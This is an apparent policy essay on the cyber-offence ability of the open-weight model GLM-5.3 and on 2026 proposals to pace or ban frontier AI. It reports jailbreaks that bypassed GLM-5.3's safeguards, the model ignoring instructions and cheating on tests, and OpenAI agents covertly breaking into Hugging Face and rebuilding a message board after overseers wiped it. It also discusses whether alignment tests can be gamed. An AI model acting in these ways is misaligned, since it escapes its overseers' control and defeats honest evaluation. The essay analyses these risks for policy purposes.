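A gap of 1.5 points is smaller than this, and equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. But the result doesn't prove that the models are equal, because the 95% range for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's.

The calculation also treats every attempt as independent. Anthropic probably gave each model ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that fails once at a particular flaw is likely to fail again. The 410 attempts are therefore weaker evidence of how the models would do on other software than attempts at 410 different flaws would be. The models came in the same order on the second set of tasks, but the gap between 4% and 6% is also too small to show that one is better if each had one attempt per task.

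Z.ai's results suggest that GLM-5.3 could find flaws as well as Mythos 5 but was worse at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 had finished 58% as many attack-development tasks as Mythos 5 after two hours and 53% as many after six, so extra time didn't close the gap. Z.ai had therefore caught up with the model Anthropic announced in April, but not with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

Anthropic also had an expert use GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. This is only one trial, but it is more worrying than ExploitBench because no fix was ready.

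### What other testers found

In a separate assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, based on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

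Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. In July the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short, specific tasks, but matched only a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks. If GLM-5.3 has the same weakness, an index that gives more weight to long attacks will put it further behind.

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

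Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. This behavior is a problem for defenders, who need a tool that stays within the systems they have permission to test, but it may not matter to a criminal.

### Weak safeguards and Anthropic's interest

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

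These tests measured whether the model would agree to help in a simulation. They didn't run the resulting code, so they can't show how many attacks would have worked. Anthropic also chose the techniques and had probably designed Claude's safeguards to resist similar ones.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 competes with them at a much lower price, and a government might restrict GLM-5.3 if it believed Anthropic. This is a good reason to be careful with the comparison of safeguards, but less of a reason to doubt the results on hacking ability. They were unflattering to Anthropic because they showed a competitor close behind, and the other testers broadly agreed with them.

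CAISI had also found independently that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Stronger refusals would have stopped casual users of GLM-5.3 but not determined ones.

### Marginal risk, step by step

A model can be dangerous without adding much danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for working out how much an open model adds. They had found that many studies of misuse skipped some of the steps, for example by showing that a model could help an attacker without checking what the attacker could do otherwise. Applied to GLM-5.3, the steps go like this:

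1. Specify the threat. A ransomware gang might turn newly announced flaws into working attacks before hospitals install the repairs. Anthropic used GLM-5.3 to write an exploit for one publicly known flaw at a cost of $20.40.
2. Work out the risk without the model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. Less skilled attackers could use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent exploit development either.
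3. Consider existing defences. Companies can install updates quickly and watch their networks for intruders, and Glasswing's members had repaired some of the flaws that GLM-5.3 might find. Volunteer maintainers were far behind.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds something. GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in Anthropic's 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of attempts. The Japanese tests also showed a large improvement.
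5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too and look for flaws in their own code. But finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to repair them.
6. State the assumptions. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, and it matters whether attackers know how to use the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an expert who thought in June that many AI-written exploits in real attacks weren't very good, and that attackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

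GLM-5.3 therefore probably added some risk, unlike the flaw Amazon found in Fable 5's safeguards, which much weaker models could reproduce. The added risk was probably greatest from moderately skilled attackers. The best government hackers didn't need the model, and complete novices may not have known how to use it.

How much risk GLM-5.3 added also depends on which models it is compared with. It was an incremental step from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but a very large one from the open models of a year earlier. As with GPT-2's staged release, comparing each model only with the one before it would miss the cumulative increase in risk.

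### No serious attack publicly linked to the model

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert argued there was little public evidence that anything had changed. According to Blanco, he knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself, with more incidents but no sudden jump. Lambert develops open models, and he admitted he still had a lot to learn about cybersecurity.

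His observation is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts. A wave of successful attacks on hospitals or power companies would have been hard to miss, even if investigators couldn't tell which model the attackers had used.

The lack of public reports linking attacks to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that nobody used it to do harm. If investigators publicly link one in ten serious attacks to the model used, the chance that *n* such attacks with GLM-5.3 would produce no public link is 0.9ⁿ. That is 59% for five attacks, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence that there weren't 50 attacks, but it hardly rules out five. One in ten may also be too high for the first month, because victims can take months to discover a break-in.

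Lambert also pointed out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. This may be partly because closed models are easier to monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers ask for, and they publish reports about the criminals they catch. Nobody can monitor a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own server this way. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models because of this monitoring.

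By late August, Mozilla and other companies had fixed many of the flaws these models can find, so the calm after GLM-5.3's release also doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have published Mythos Preview in April.

Lambert soon had doubts. In late October developers disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a code-storage service, that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that Black October marked the start of AI's cyber risks materialising. Just before he published, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

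It is unclear whether anyone used GLM-5.3 in these events. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and disclosures would also rise sharply if defenders were using AI well. Lambert read the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, and he noted that thieves robbed cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed. Finding GLM-5.3 on an attacker's server, or logs that matched its output, would be much better evidence of its use.

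### Whether a ban could reach a Chinese developer

In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. *Where the Weight Lies*, an article by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare, examines what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

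The United States could ban American developers from publishing powerful models, but Z.ai could continue to publish its own. It could also ban American websites from hosting GLM-5.3 and American companies from running it. That would inconvenience Z.ai, whose models are popular with Western developers, but people could still get the weights from a site in another country or from someone who already had them. According to Anthropic, several developers had published versions with the refusals removed within days of the release.

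In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Before a model is published, the obvious ones are the chips its developer needs for training and, if the developer relies on distillation, its access to stronger American models. Chip controls have their own problems, and may even give Chinese labs a reason to publish their models.

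Once a model's weights are published, the best remaining way to limit its use is probably to control access to the computers that run it. GLM-5.3 shares GLM-5.2's base model, so its weights presumably need about 372 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. Many attackers would have to rent computers with that much memory, and a government could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. But Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has less than half as many parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to sell access to such models from their own servers, as they already sell stolen passwords and malicious software.

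A ban on using GLM-5.3 could backfire in the way Howard feared licensing would, by taking the model mainly from defenders who obey the law. The harm would depend on whether those defenders could get a good closed model instead. In July, Hugging Face couldn't get one that would do the work, but a defender with verified access to a closed model might lose little from the ban.

A ban that bound Z.ai would need the Chinese government's cooperation. China has its own hospitals and banks to protect, and at least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, took the risk seriously enough to wait two weeks. Other governments might be reluctant to join, because a model that Washington can't switch off is worth more to them after the June order.

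### Delay, training data and stronger defences

A longer delay would be easier to agree on than a ban. Two weeks did little for volunteer maintainers, but a few months would let a company like Mozilla use the model to find and repair hundreds of flaws in its software. However, developers who wait may lose customers to competitors who don't. A delay would work best if the leading open-weight developers agreed on its length in advance and used the time to get repairs to users.

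Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. No law required this, and the method doesn't depend on refusals that other people can remove.

Removing such material probably has a limited effect on a model's hacking ability, because much of that ability seems to come from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot's customers want. Removal should work better in biology, where a model is less likely to work out the missing facts.

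Z.ai had a similar choice. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so the improvement in hacking came from later training, some of which Z.ai could have left out. Leaving it out would also have made the model less useful for finding and repairing flaws. Other people could still have added some of that training, because they already had GLM-5.2's weights. Saxe warns that attackers can fine-tune open models to make them better at hacking.

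Saxe would rather help defenders move faster. He points out that they outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He wants the best hacking abilities of closed models to be widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse, and he wants American labs to publish more open models. He argues that attackers will have good open models anyway, so restricting closed ones mostly hurts defenders.

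This argument is more convincing now that GLM-5.3 is available than it was in April, when no open model came close to Mythos Preview. It still doesn't justify removing every restriction, because GPT-6 Astra and other newer closed models are well ahead of GLM-5.3. Defenders outnumber attackers, but that helps less than Saxe suggests if most defenders are slow to install patches.

Police can make attacks more expensive by targeting the servers criminals use. Lawfare describes how Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one criminal network, while Dutch police cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Similar operations could target anyone selling access to GLM-5.3 for hacking. But criminal services often recover. Police disrupted one called Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October.

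## The 2026 proposals to slow or ban frontier development

Governments can do little to withdraw a dangerous model once anyone can download it. Three proposals from 2026 would act earlier, by slowing or banning the development of stronger models. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and in November, Dario Amodei outlined a plan for legislation. None of these proposals is law, so the evidence about the effects of such limits comes mostly from what a few companies have done voluntarily.

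### What each proposal would restrict

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the mildest of the proposals. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that its first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI is used to build better AI. The 2023 pause letter demanded a six-month stop, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that this one does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want a way to slow development to be ready before anyone has to decide whether to use it.

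Amodei went further. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
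- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, with the power to block training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

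Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build successively better models faster than people can check the results. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the proposed prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

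| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's plan | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would restrict | Nothing yet | Risky training and releases, and the use of a new model to build the next | Superintelligence and, temporarily, all advanced AI development |
| For whom | Eventually frontier developers in every country | Companies at or near the frontier | Any person or organisation |
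| For how long | Not stated | 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model, or until a blocked model passes | Permanently for superintelligence, and until the agency has rules for the rest |
| How it would be enforced | Not stated | Regulators or licensed testers could block a model | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

### Nobody can show that the next models will be safe

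Supporters of all three proposals worry about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model could do serious damage even if no criminal asked it to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

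The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

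METR's reassurance rested on the model being too weak to do much harm, which is very little evidence that a stronger model would be safe. The review was also limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic didn't remove anything.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again found the risk low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a related METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

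OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in suggests how long it can take a company to understand its own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the engineers took to understand what they had seen. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

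But waiting helps only if developers can learn something during the delay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. If so, a model could be held back for 90 days, pass every test and still be misaligned. Cotra's argument supports more research and openness about evidence at least as much as it supports a fixed delay.

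### What one company can do alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among developers that they may soon need to slow down but cannot do it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where the problem comes from someone misjudging a risk, every developer here could judge the risk correctly and still go too fast.

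Anthropic has tested how far a single company can slow down on its own. It delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay used up about half of it.

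So the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the July incident, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Amodei says the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work is useful, but it does more to protect the weights from theft than to show that a model is aligned. Anthropic's delay is also less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone, which suggests how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

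### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He objects to the government having to approve models, not to companies slowing down. In September he told them to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

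Some evidence supports his suspicion. Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. The part of Amodei's plan that ties training to safety improvements would also favour companies with large safety teams, such as Anthropic.

The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would hurt the leading company most. The first developer to train a much stronger model would have to wait while its competitors catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. The plan also exempts small developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stronger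 laws in most areas, which a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to request.

Amodei also wants to keep liability, but thinks it isn't enough by itself. He is probably right about the largest harms. A company worth a trillion dollars can't pay for ten trillion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid causing damage on that scale.

Karpf worries that the industry will end up policing itself, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's worry. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can currently look and warn but can't stop anything. The testers Amodei proposes could, but their independence would depend especially on who pays them and whether a company can veto what they publish, as Anthropic could with METR's October review.

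### LeCun and the cost of waiting

LeCun thinks slowing AI down goes against the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that put reason and free inquiry above inherited authority. This objection applies more to the bill than to Amodei's plan, because a permanent ban would put some research off limits, perhaps including research into how to make superintelligence safe. Under Amodei's plan, scientists could still publish and argue about anything, and the public would learn more about companies' risks and incidents than it does now. Drug companies also have to wait for trials, and few people think that goes against the Enlightenment.

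LeCun's objection is stronger as a point about lost benefits. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI would mean that some people die of diseases it could have cured.

A rough calculation can compare the harm from waiting with the risk from AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a 90-day wait postponed this by the full 90 days. About 7.4 million people would then die who would otherwise have lived. The wait would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8.3 billion people by at least 0.09 percentage points.

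Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts that chance above 10% within a decade, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. On his estimate, the wait would be worthwhile if it removed only about a hundredth of the risk. Someone who put the chance at 0.01% should oppose the wait, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't make up for the lost lives. LeCun, who calls Amodei deluded, is presumably closer to the second view. Much of their disagreement about slowing down is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, which appeals to the Enlightenment can't settle.

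### Whether the bill would outlaw existing systems

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill covers models people already use. It has a good case, judging by the wording of the official summary. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than usual, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

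The first definition doesn't say which humans count or how broad the range must be. GPT-6 Astra would probably beat an average adult at mathematics, programming, translation and law, and Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". A prosecutor could argue that the model therefore meets the definition, and a defence lawyer could answer that it still does worse than people at many ordinary jobs. Nobody knows which argument a court would accept.

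If the prosecutor won, companies would have to withdraw models that hospitals and software maintainers use to find flaws, while criminals could keep using GLM-5.3. The ban could then backfire on cybersecurity in the way Howard predicted licensing would.

This is a drafting problem, and legislators could fix much of it by limiting the ban to systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly everything. But a developer might not know until after training that a model had crossed this higher threshold, which is one reason to ban a method of development instead. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

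### Whether a rival would take the lead

Politicians most often hear the objection that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies slow down. Slowing down would backfire in the strict sense if the new leaders were less careful and this made a catastrophe more likely. The size of this danger depends on the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and on how much work a waiting period would prevent.

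The worst case is that American developers stop all work during the wait while Chinese developers continue at full speed:

| American lead before the wait | Lead after 60 days | Lead after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 9 months |

Even then, a single 60-day wait wouldn't erase a seven-month lead. But the wait would recur with each much stronger model, and after three or four waits the lead would be gone.

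Amodei's proposal is much milder than this worst case, since researchers could carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research *n* times as fast as people working without AI, and the previous one makes it *m* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

days lost = w × (1 − m/n)

METR's finding suggests that *n* is now close to 2. If *m* is 1.6, which is a guess, developers lose 18 days of progress during a 90-day wait and 12 during a 60-day wait. A seven-month lead would last through 11 of the 90-day waits. Tighter chip controls, which Amodei wants alongside the plan, could offset some of the loss. By the earlier estimate, halving China's computing power would add three to five months to the lead.

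Waiting would delay research more as models took over more of the work. If a new model made research ten times as fast and its predecessor only doubled the speed, a 90-day wait would set research back 72 days. If a model could build its successor in a week without human help, a developer that never waited could produce 52 generations in a year, and one that waited 90 days each time could produce about four. The objection is therefore weak now, but it would become very strong if full recursive self-improvement arrived and only one country was waiting, which is also when a wait would be most useful for safety.

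Domestic developers could also get around the rule. If it applied only to a "much stronger" model, a company could build a series of slightly stronger ones and never trigger it. To prevent this, regulators would have to count the total improvement since the last wait.

### What verification would change

If China waited as well, neither country would fall behind the other, and the objection would mostly disappear. Each government would need a way to know whether the other was complying. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

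AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Large training runs are difficult to hide, but a model helping with AI research looks much like a model writing any other software. Inspectors would probably have to read the records of what developers asked it to do. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this inside American companies. China would want similar evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to buildings that hold their model weights. A neutral body might be more acceptable.

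Verification must be quick compared with the lead, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If inspectors would discover a secret breach within two months, a cheating country could gain about two months at most. Its rival could tolerate that with a seven-month lead, but not with a one-month lead. The same applies to American companies, which would need to detect each other's breaches sooner because their leads over each other are shorter.

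Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, although he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't verify that countries are complying with an agreement, but it is a first step. The July letter is also easiest to defend as a first step, because developing ways to check compliance costs little and doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

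### Resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an alternative to both racing ahead and stopping. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. A hospital that gets a better model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

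They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, and open-ended tasks, such as deciding which research question is worth asking. If AI progress depends heavily on open-ended tasks, automation might speed up parts of the work without starting a runaway feedback loop.

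They prioritise institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Building resilience would include repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals to keep operating during a cyberattack.

Resilience has a large practical advantage over the three proposals. It works against a model from any country, including one whose weights are already public, and it doesn't depend on China's cooperation. If superintelligence never arrives, the money spent on resilience still does some good. But the slow pace at which organisations change gives less protection than one might hope, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to reorganise a company first. Resilience would also do little against a system much more capable than people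 and actively working against them, which is what supporters of a ban fear.

The two approaches can help each other, because defenders need time. But a government that imposed a wait without paying for more maintainers would waste much of that time. Each week, open-source maintainers were repairing about 23 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, they would repair about 300 in 90 days, or 7% of the reports still open in November.

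### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have called for a bill on AI's dangers and could pass one, though the White House may resist. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

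The full ban is the least likely to pass. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the ban would get. The current Congress is about to end, so he and Casar will have to introduce the bill in the new one. Sanders repeated his call for a ban in a Senate speech in early December, but Casar's interest in a narrower version suggests that at least one sponsor sees a need to compromise.

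Amodei's plan has powerful supporters in the industry, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress could pass parts of the plan separately. Embedded evaluators probably have the best chance, because Anthropic already works with them and, according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A legal power to block training would be much harder to pass while Sacks is advising the president. The waiting period's chances may depend on whether OpenAI, Google and the others have adopted Anthropic's 14-day version by the time Congress votes.
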